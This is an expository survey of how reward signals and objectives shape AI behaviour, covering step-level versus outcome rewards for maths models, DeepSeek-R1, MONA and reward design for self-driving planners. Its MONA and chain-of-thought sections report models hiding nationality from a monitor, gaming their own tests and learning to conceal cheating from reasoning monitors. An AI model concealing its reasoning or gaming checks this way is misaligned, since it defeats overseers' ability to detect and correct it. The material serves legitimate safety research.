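They measured two kinds of mistake. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of solutions with the right answer that contain at least one wrong step, according to human raters. In one such solution, to a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days, the model multiplied the right numbers and correctly answered 12, but it also wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

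For the outcome-based version, the researchers showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written. At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers then either took the most common answer or chose one with the help of a reward model, a second network that estimates whether a solution is correct.

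| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
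| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers and needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds. But more of those right answers came with wrong steps. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. In the first two rows, the trace error is 7.9% for the model trained on final answers and 4.8% for the model trained on steps if both raters have to find a mistake, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

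Surprisingly, the reward model trained on final answers matched people's labels for individual steps more often (85%) than it matched the final-answer labels it had been trained to predict (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-based model using this reward model's scores, instead of only checking whether its final answers were correct, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

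Outcome labels can sometimes train a network to judge steps, but Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. When a system can raise reported satisfaction by manipulating its users, a bad step improves the result, and a reward model trained on results would learn to score that step highly.

### 800,000 judgements

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested step-level feedback on harder problems, from a dataset called MATH. At OpenAI, they had people mark the steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, which produced about 800,000 labels. They then trained a reward model, based on GPT-4, to predict these labels. It scored a whole solution by its estimate of the probability that every step was correct:

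score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the estimated probability that step i is correct.

A separate model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the reward model trained on steps picked one solution per problem. Its picks had the right answer 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers did just slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

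The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the kind of feedback wasn't the only difference between them. So Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, changing only the labels, and step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The large model's labels for whole solutions worked better than an automatic check of the answer, because the model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

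This is good evidence that step labels help a reward model find right answers. But Lightman and colleagues measured success only by final answers, so the result doesn't show how often the chosen solutions contained a wrong step. They also didn't train the model that wrote the solutions to raise the reward model's score. That would be a harder test, because the model could raise the score by leaving steps out. Under their formula, ten steps each rated 98% likely to be correct score 0.82, while 40 such steps score 0.45.

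### Why checking the answer became common

Human step labels are expensive, especially in subjects that require experts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a model continues a partial solution many times and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the last step of the partial solution scores 0.75. The method needs no human to label steps, but much of Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument no longer applies, because a step counts as good if it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not anyone understands why.

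*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-level reward models typically fail to generalise beyond the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks to harder problems, and that they do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could get without having its reasoning steps judged. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning with just two rewards. One was for a correct result, which a program checked against a known answer or, for code, by running test cases. The other was for format, such as marking where the reasoning began and ended. DeepSeek placed no conditions on the content of the reasoning because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

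For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Training then compared each response's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A positive A makes the response more likely in future, and a negative A makes it less likely. Suppose all 16 responses have the right format, and the four correct ones earn one extra point. Each correct response gets an A of about 1.7, and each of the 12 wrong ones gets about −0.6. The same A applies to everything in a response, so a wrong step before a right answer is reinforced as much as the good steps around it.

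R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek concluded that the main requirements were hard questions, "a reliable verifier" and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation.

DeepSeek had tried step-level reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists the reasons for dropping them. The researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also thought that using a model to score steps inevitably led to reward hacking, where the trained model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Retraining the reward model in response would have made the process more complicated. These reasons come from practical experience, and DeepSeek doesn't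 present them as the result of a controlled comparison like Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiment.

As Karpathy noted, outcome rewards became a standard part of training in maths and coding. They spread there partly because a program can mark millions of attempts with little computation by comparing two numbers, and it gives no credit for a wrong step that looks plausible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also says DeepSeek chose outcome rewards mainly because answers in these subjects can be checked, and adds that such rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

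DeepSeek ran into that limit when training its finished model, R1. It used a learned reward model to judge helpfulness, but included these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, it relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

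### Keeping later rewards away from earlier steps

Designers can score every step and still get steps that serve a hidden purpose, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores together. An early step then earns credit for making a later step more successful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove that credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximises

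r(s, a) + expected total of all later rewards

With MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, and can use any amount of research, but mustn't see what actually happens after the action. The agent can still learn to follow long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is worthwhile.

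Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on loan decisions with a small version of the Gemini model. In the first step, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. In the second, the model accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten version alone. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A model that judged by cash flow would therefore be right about 70% of the time, while one that hid nationality in the rewritten version could be right every time.

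Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to let an applicant's nationality influence its summaries without mentioning it. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The first summary favored acceptance and the second favored rejection, matching the decisions that the constructed data rewarded. The monitor almost never flagged such summaries because they did not mention nationality. Across many applications, changing only the nationality greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

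With MONA, the reward for the decision never reached the step that wrote the summary, so training did not push the model to adjust the tone. The monitor again had almost nothing to penalise, but this time changing the nationality made little difference. The model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

The summary works like an interface in a jointly trained car, where the planner's error can change what perception reports. The reward for the decision changed the summary in the same way. MONA prevented this by cutting the connection from that reward back to the summary, which is the kind of connection end-to-end training relies on.

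The source of the approval mattered. In another version, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Step labels based on counting successful continuations have a similar weakness, because they also depend on results.

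### What MONA gives up

In the loan experiment, MONA reached about 70% accuracy when 100% was possible. It was right to give up the extra accuracy, because it came from information the model wasn't supposed to use. In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, the model's programs scored lower on its own tests but were better programs, as measured by a separate set of good tests.

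MONA reduces performance when a strategy is good but the overseer can't see why. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. Go's written rules settle who won, so giving up that performance would not make the program safer. MONA makes more sense when people trust neither the measure of the result nor their own ability to recognise a harmful plan. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for present systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

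MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that a model can complete in one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The model can also still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and it's unclear how small the steps would need to be for a much more capable system.

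Designers can compromise by letting the agent optimise over a few steps instead of one. The researchers tried this in a simple grid world, where an agent earned one point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both, which raised its score as long as it took fewer than 100 extra moves. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to learn to block the camera, but they also performed better when the approval was inaccurate. Most of the evidence for MONA comes from small experiments like this one, and both of the language-model tasks had only two steps.

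### Why developers leave the reasoning unscored

OpenAI tries to avoid scoring what a model writes while it reasons (its chain of thought), though Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument might suggest that developers should score all of it. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that automated graders don't see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

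The reason is that developers also use the chain of thought as evidence. If a model writes that it is going to cheat on a task, a monitor can catch it. Suppose cheating earns g more than doing the task properly, and a grader subtracts p whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Hiding the plan makes the task harder and costs c. Compared with doing the task properly, the model gains

g − p if it cheats and writes about it

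g − c if it cheats and doesn't write about it

A large enough penalty makes open cheating score worse than not cheating, but it doesn't affect hidden cheating, which still scores better whenever c is less than g. If the model can't cheat without working out the plan in writing, c is high and the penalty works as intended. Otherwise, the model may learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping, because training reinforces whichever responses score best.

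Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 100 runs and mentions it in nine of the traces. The other 91 traces look clean, and one of them (about 1%) comes from a run in which the model cheated. If training on the trace reduces the mentions to one but the model still cheats in 10 runs, 99 traces look clean. Nine of those (about 9%) come from runs in which it cheated. A developer would then see fewer warnings, although the model cheats as often as before and a clean trace is weaker evidence that it didn't.

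The loan experiment shows that a model can pass information through text without alerting a monitor, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty causes the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally had the monitor reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid nationality. They think the model already tended to leave it out before this training.

This problem affects some kinds of process supervision more than others. The people who labelled lines of algebra for Lightman and colleagues could check whether each line was right without knowing how the model had arrived at it, because the line was part of the solution. But a developer who reads a chain of thought for signs of cheating needs the text to reflect what produces the model's behaviour. Uesato and colleagues had already warned that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent a network's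 internal reasoning, and rewarding text that looks good can add to the mismatch.

Graders had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, as Redwood Research discusses in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found evidence that made it less concerned about these particular incidents, and Redwood, an outside research group, mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure from such grading would make chains of thought less useful for monitoring.

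When DeepSeek trained R1, it scored helpfulness only on the final summary, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but it scored safety on the whole response, including the reasoning.

Reasoning can become hard to read when it isn't scored, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, and a reward for the answer changes both. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero's reasoning only for format, and it was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes testing, both during training and before deployment, how well monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

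## Can what people want be written down?

Outcome rewards became common in maths partly because a program can check the answer to a problem. Driving has fewer such checks, and Tesla gave up its separate modules partly because it found human values hard to codify. Researchers have still tried to codify them, in rewards that train simulated cars and in scores that rank planners. Anyone can read these formulas and work out what they imply, including where they are wrong. Other researchers train systems to copy human drivers, which avoids writing most of these values down, but they still need to measure how good the copy is, and that measure can also be wrong.

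### Hints in place of goals

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from venues that focus on driving. They then studied ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten fully described its reward and the other settings that defined the task.

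Textbooks advise designers to reward the outcome they want and leave the method to the learner. Knox and colleagues were confident that the rewards in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed included hints about how to drive, a practice called reward shaping. Two more papers were borderline. Some rewards gave points for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles. Others took points away for changing lanes, leaving the lane centre or turning the steering wheel.

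Such hints describe what good drivers usually do, but they can do harm when a car optimises them. A penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to give an erratic driver more room. In a paper on a racing game, the researchers reported that their cars missed the best line partly because the reward encouraged them to always stay in the middle of the track. Designers can add hints in ways that provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but of the papers studied closely, none of the eight that used hints discussed such a guarantee.

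All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted the terms or weights until the trained car drove acceptably. This makes it hard to interpret the numbers as what anyone wanted. A weight may be 0.5 because one algorithm happened to drive well with it after a certain amount of training.

### What a crash costs

Knox and colleagues next compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the other it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could score both trips under nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth task, a collision seemed impossible), and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

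The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017 gave one point for each metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 points for the damage from even the worst crash. For a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues estimate 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Setting off therefore scores better than staying parked, even if the car is certain to crash halfway. Avoiding the crash still scores higher, because a crash ends the drive and the car loses the points for the remaining metres.

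To find out how much risk a reward permits, the team looked for the point at which driving and staying parked score the same on average. If p is the probability of arriving and G is the total reward, then at that point

G(parked) = p × G(arrived) + (1 − p) × G(crashed)

A simple reward might give 100 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked score the same when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0. That gives p = 1/3, or two crashes for every arrival. On a 1 km trip, each crash covers half a kilometre and each arrival covers one, so the car crashes twice in two kilometres. Under this reward, driving scores higher than staying parked for any car that crashes less than once per kilometre.

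The same reasoning gives the penalty P that designers need if they want at least D kilometres per crash, on trips of L kilometres that earn R for arriving:

P = R × (D/L − 1/2)

If people want no more than one crash per 800,000 km, and a 1 km trip is worth 100 points, the penalty for a crash needs to be about 80 million points. The penalty of 50 was too small by a factor of 1.6 million.

If a 10 km trip also earns 100 points, then with a penalty of 80 million the car can crash at most once per 8 million km, so it has to be ten times safer per kilometre than on a 1 km trip. To keep the standard per kilometre constant, designers would have to make longer trips worth more. Either choice is defensible, but a designer who fixes both the reward and the penalty has chosen a stricter standard for longer trips, and may not have considered the alternative.

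Of the two rewards that ranked parking above crashing, one scored driving and parking equally at about one crash per kilometre, and the other at about one per 110 metres. Knox and colleagues compared these with police-reported crash rates for American drivers and with a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, which they made by multiplying that age group's crash risk by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would still have scored better by driving than by staying parked.

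### Why the penalties stayed small

These figures depend on many assumptions. Where a paper gave too little information about the length of a trip, the team assumed 1 km, and it guessed some speeds. It ignored discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, although nearly all the papers used it in training. One of the nine rewards came from the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody. Knox and colleagues expect that other assumptions would change the numbers but not the pattern, which seems right given how large the gaps are. They don't mean to condemn the papers, which they consider excellent in many ways. The papers are research projects, so they don't show what rewards companies write. Waymo, for example, hasn't explained how its Critic weighs comfort against progress.

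Researchers also have a practical reason to keep the penalty small. An untrained system crashes on most trips, so it may quickly learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either method would separate what the designers want from the numbers used to help an untrained system learn.

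The review is strong evidence that capable researchers can write very bad objectives. It also shows that outsiders can find the mistakes with about a page of arithmetic per paper. They couldn't do this for a network trained only on recorded driving, because its loss doesn't specify how bad a crash is. They would have to estimate that from how the car behaves, which is difficult because crashes are rare.

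### A reward with one main term

Knox and colleagues asked for evidence that cars could learn without so many hints. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, provided some. At each time step, their reward is

r = c × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where c is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each p equals 1 unless the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit, in which case it falls below 1. Any major infraction ends the drive, and a collision or a red-light violation also costs T = 1.

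They compared this with the reward from Roach, an earlier system, which adds up points for matching a desired speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules calculate those desired values, so the reward largely describes how to drive. The reward also had a loophole. A car stopped at a red light matches the desired speed of zero perfectly, and the simulator's lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red.

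The table gives driving scores in CARLA, where 100 means completing every route without an infraction. A batch is the amount of experience used in each network update.

| Reward | Batches of 256 steps | Batches of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, mainly route completion | 21 | 38 |

The detailed reward worked better with small batches. With larger ones, cars trained on it often got stuck standing still, because a stationary car keeps its points for position and heading. Larger batches make it practical to train on much more experience, and cars trained with the simple reward for 300 million steps scored 64, compared with 22 for the original Roach method. A rule-based planner scored higher than both, at 73, but it received information about upcoming hazards that no existing perception system could supply. Hints therefore seem to help when experience is limited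 but hinder learning when it is plentiful, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict.

The simple reward would still fail the test with the parked car. A full route is worth 100 points and a collision loses 1, so a clean drive that ends in a crash halfway scores 49, while a parked car scores nothing. The effective penalty for a crash also falls during the trip. If we ignore discounting, a crash at the start forfeits about 101 points, and one after 95% of the route forfeits 6. Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty small so that it wouldn't deter a beginner from driving, a reason Knox and colleagues had discussed. In practice, their cars hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach's did. The reward is good enough to train a car that has to drive, but people shouldn't use it to judge whether the car is safe enough to go out.

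The reward became slightly more complex in a second simulator, nuPlan. Each run there lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, so the team added a bonus for every moment without a serious infraction. Comfort was harder to define. "Comfort is not a physical quantity but a subjective human feeling," Jaeger and colleagues write, and CARLA has no human data from which to set limits. They chose wide limits and warn that the driving might feel uncomfortable in a real car.

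### How recorded drivers score

Researchers also write objectives to judge driving after the fact. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that plays a planned trajectory through a simple simulation, while other road users follow their recorded paths. Its first version calculates

score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

N depends on whether the car causes a collision and D on whether it leaves the drivable area. P measures progress, T checks whether the car leaves enough time before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that a zero for either N or D makes the whole score zero, whereas a planner can make up for a lower value on one of the terms in brackets with a higher value on another. Losing all the comfort points lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the progress points, because 5 × 0.4 = 2. Anyone who thinks comfort should count for more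 can propose a specific weight for it.

A careful human can lose points under this formula. According to *MORE* (2026), the benchmark measures progress against a safe maximum estimated by PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. A driver who passes every other check but makes 80% of that progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 92 out of 100. The driver may have lost those points by being timid or by slowing down to let someone out of a side street.

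Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored recorded human driving on a similar metric in nuPlan. The human drivers scored 94 when the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and 80 when those vehicles reacted to the car. PDM-Closed, the team's own planner, scored 93 and 92 in the same two settings.

These scores don't establish that the planner drives better than people. A recorded driver can't respond when a simulated vehicle does something new, so much of the drop from 94 to 80 probably comes from replaying old decisions in new traffic. Dauner and colleagues attribute part of the smaller shortfall to the simulator's controller, which sometimes drifts away from the recorded path. PDM-Closed also picks its trajectory with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own, so its result partly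 measures how well it optimises the test. When a human scores below 100, the driver, the rule or the simulator may be at fault, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

NAVSIM's second version added checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. But if the recorded human driver scores zero on a check, the car doesn't lose points for failing it in the same scene. *DriveFuture* (2026) explains that this avoids false penalties, which can arise when a label is wrong or the situation required the manoeuvre.

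Elluswamy's puddle example shows the effect of the exception. *CodeWAM* (2026) lists limits under which a car that travels six metres or more in the oncoming lane within one second gets zero for driving direction, and therefore zero overall. At 10 metres per second, a detour around the puddle could easily exceed this limit. But the penalty disappears if the recorded driver made the same detour, so the same manoeuvre can get a good score or zero depending on what that driver did.

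This combines a written rule with a human example for cases the rule gets wrong. The idea is reasonable, but this version is crude, because a human driver who strays across the line for no good reason excuses every car tested on that scene.

Researchers have also started to train on these scores. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), for example, describes a network that learns from several possible trajectories and their scores, instead of only the one the driver took. This gives the network more information about what else would have been acceptable. It also makes the benchmark part of the objective, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of good driving in general.

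### When a closer copy drives worse

Imitation seems to avoid these problems, because the recording defines good driving. Its usual test is open-loop error, the distance between the planned path and the path the driver took. Dauner and colleagues compared this test with driving in simulation. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Planner | Match with the recorded driver | Driving in reactive traffic |
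|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a learned planner that sees its route and its own motion but no other road users | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, a learned planner | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, a learned planner | 64 | 72 |
| IDM, a car-following rule more than 20 years old | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which extends IDM | 42 | 92 |

PDM-Open, the planner that matched human driving most closely, had no information about other vehicles. In one scene, the IDM planner matched the human driver poorly because it chose a different lane, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the driver's lane, but its small errors accumulated once it was controlling the car, and it eventually left the road.

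Dauner and colleagues also improved the match with human plans without changing how the car drove. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each eight-second plan, so the team left those two seconds alone and trained a network to make the rest look more like a human's plan. The match score doubled from 42 to 84. When the network could change the first two seconds as well, the match score rose to 87, but the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

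*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness in nuScenes, the dataset on which Hu and colleagues had tested UniAD. A small network that received only the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left" had an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for UniAD, which used cameras and the same kind of motion data. Both had a collision rate of 0.37%. One reason is that 73.9% of the data shows cars going straight, when continuing the same motion usually works.

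The ranking changed when Li and colleagues measured how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. The rate was 2.93% for the small network and 1.59% for UniAD. They also tested the written cost that pushes UniAD's finished path away from other road users. It reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The cost contained no term for the edge of the road, so the optimiser could lower the risk of collision by raising the risk of leaving the road. This written objective failed because it was incomplete, and the usual open-loop measures had not detected the failure.

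Averages can hide improvements too. When Li and colleagues trained a simple planner to map lanes as well as plan, its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns made up only about 13% of the test scenes, so they had little effect on the overall results.

### Copying the wrong reason

Imitation can also fail because a network learns to rely on something that accompanies the driver's decision rather than on the reason for it. De Haan and colleagues called this problem causal confusion in 2019.

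Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a system records ten frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the driver's next action is the same as the last one, to stay still. A network can predict 99.7% of these actions correctly with the rule "do what you did last". When the network drives, it stops at the light and never moves again, because its last action was always to stay still. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help much, since the rule fits them just as well.

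Dauner and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave a simple version of PDM-Open the car's motion over the previous two seconds. Its score for matching human drivers rose from 69 to 72, but its driving score in reactive traffic fell from 51 to 38.

Li and colleagues tested the same kind of reliance by changing the inputs to VAD, another network that plans from camera images. Blank images reduced its detection score to zero, yet its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. In most of these scenes, the network was mainly continuing the car's current motion. The loss did little to discourage it from ignoring the road, though nobody had intended that.

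Imitation has improved in the years since these results. In 2023, no learned planner in the comparison by Dauner and colleagues drove as well as the old IDM rule. In 2025, Jaeger and colleagues repeated the test with newer systems. An imitation planner called Diffusion Planner scored 90 in traffic that followed its recorded paths and 83 in traffic that reacted, beating IDM in both. The lower score in reactive traffic suggests that imitation still has trouble when other road users don't behave as they did in the recordings.

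CaRL, which learned by trial and error from its short written reward, scored 91 in both kinds of traffic. With a billion steps of training, it reached 93 in reactive traffic, slightly above the rule-based PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW, another system trained by trial and error, reached 94. Its designers trained a network to drive under many different reward weightings and chose among them afterwards, so they still had to decide what matters most.

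The best results in this group come from combining learned behaviour with a written goal, so neither side of the dispute can fully claim them. They also come from a simulator that gives the planner the exact position of everything. They show that a written goal can be good enough to learn from when perception is perfect, but not how well it works when the car misjudges what is around it.

### What people can specify

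People can specify events that a program can detect from positions and a map, such as a car colliding, leaving the road or crossing the stop line at a red light. Even these definitions involve some judgement. CARLA blames the tested car when another vehicle hits it from behind, and these collisions are one of CaRL's two main kinds of failure there. NAVSIM counts only collisions that the tested car causes. People can still state each rule and argue about which is fairer.

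Acceptable risk can also be written down, although many people would rather not do it. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights for unrelated units. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. At that value, and ignoring everything else, a $10 trip is justified only if driving causes fewer than one death per 1.16 million trips. Because this standard is explicit, people who find it too lax can propose another.

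Progress along a route is hard to value. A designer could reward the share of the route that the car completes. Knox and colleagues compare a service that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both earn the same average reward, but the researchers would much rather use the second for their own commutes. The value of half a trip depends on where it leaves the passenger, and sometimes on whether they were going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack.

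Traffic law is already written down, but copying its rules isn't enough to produce an objective. The penalties include fines, lost time and prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another, and the rules vary between regions. A reward based only on the driver's penalties would also leave out the harm an offence does to other people. The rules have exceptions too, such as when a police officer waves a car through a red light. NAVSIM handles exceptions by following what the recorded driver did, which works only for situations that have been recorded.

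Passenger experience is the hardest thing to specify. A passenger may be frightened when a driver brakes late, even if the car was never in danger, because for a moment the passenger can't tell whether the driver has seen the hazard. A limit on deceleration wouldn't capture this. Designers could ask passengers to rate each ride, or check whether they book again, but ratings can be biased and people also book again because a service is cheap. Recordings of human driving can help here, as Elluswamy argued about braking. They are less useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, since they contain few crashes and drivers often take risks they wouldn't defend.

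Deciding whose preferences count is a separate problem. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives. They found no research on how to measure whether one objective serves all of them better than another.

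## Do readable intermediate outputs show what the system pursues?

A driving network that learns from recordings has no written reward for outsiders to check, so designers often let them inspect its intermediate outputs instead. A screen may show the pedestrians the car has detected, or a sentence may explain why the car slowed down.

Suppose a car stops at a stop sign and its screen shows a stop sign. An engineer can look up the training objective, which might be to match recorded drivers, and confirm that the screen matches the street, but she still wouldn't know why the car stopped. The network may have responded to the sign or to the brake lights of the car in front, or it may have continued a deceleration that had already begun. All of these produce the same stop here, but they may lead to different behavior at a junction with a sign and no other car.

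She can find out by deleting the sign from the intermediate output and leaving the camera images unchanged. If the car still stops, the stop didn't depend on that output. How the parts connect determines whether the stop can depend on the output at all. Let x be the sensor input, c the readable output and y the action.

| Arrangement | How the network computes the action | Effect of editing c |
|---|---|---|
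| Bottleneck | y = f(c) | The action can change, because f receives nothing else |
| Side channel | y = f(c, x) | The action may change, but f can recover the deleted information from x |
| Auxiliary output | y = h(x) | None |

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) distinguished these arrangements and ran controlled tests of the first. In a concept bottleneck model, a network predicts concepts that people have named and then computes its answer from those predictions alone.

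### Correcting a network by hand

Koh and colleagues used two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird in photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

They trained the two halves of each model in three ways. In independent training, the first half learns to predict people's concept labels, and the second half learns to get from the true labels to the answer. In sequential training, the second half learns from the first half's predictions instead, including their errors. In joint training, both halves learn at once by minimising

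L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L_C(g(x), c)

where g is the first half, f is the second, L_Y penalises wrong answers, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ close to zero, this becomes ordinary end-to-end training.

| Training | X-ray error, on a scale of 0 to 3 | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
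| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as an auxiliary output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model matched the network without concepts after training on only about a quarter of the data, which fits Mobileye's argument that labelled intermediate concepts reduce the number of examples needed. On the birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy, but joint training recovered most of the loss. The auxiliary version identified birds most accurately, but editing a concept cannot change its answer.

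Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert who replaces predicted concepts with the true ones. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When the expert corrected all ten, the independent model did best, because its second half had learned from true concepts.

Joint training made correction less reliable. One joint X-ray model was trained with a λ of only 0.01, which gave the answer much more weight than the concepts. Replacing its concepts with the true ones made its answers slightly worse. The joint bird model in the table had the lowest error of the three bottleneck models, but correction didn't improve it. Passing probabilities to the second half instead of raw scores restored the benefit, but raised the error before correction from 19.9% to 22.4%. The problem with the birds may be partly technical, since a raw score has no true value to copy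 in and the researchers had to choose a typically high or low one.

They concluded that accurate concepts and accurate answers don't guarantee that correction will work. In one comparison, they replaced the second half of the X-ray models with a simpler linear one. Accuracy before correction stayed about the same, yet correction helped less, and they couldn't explain why.

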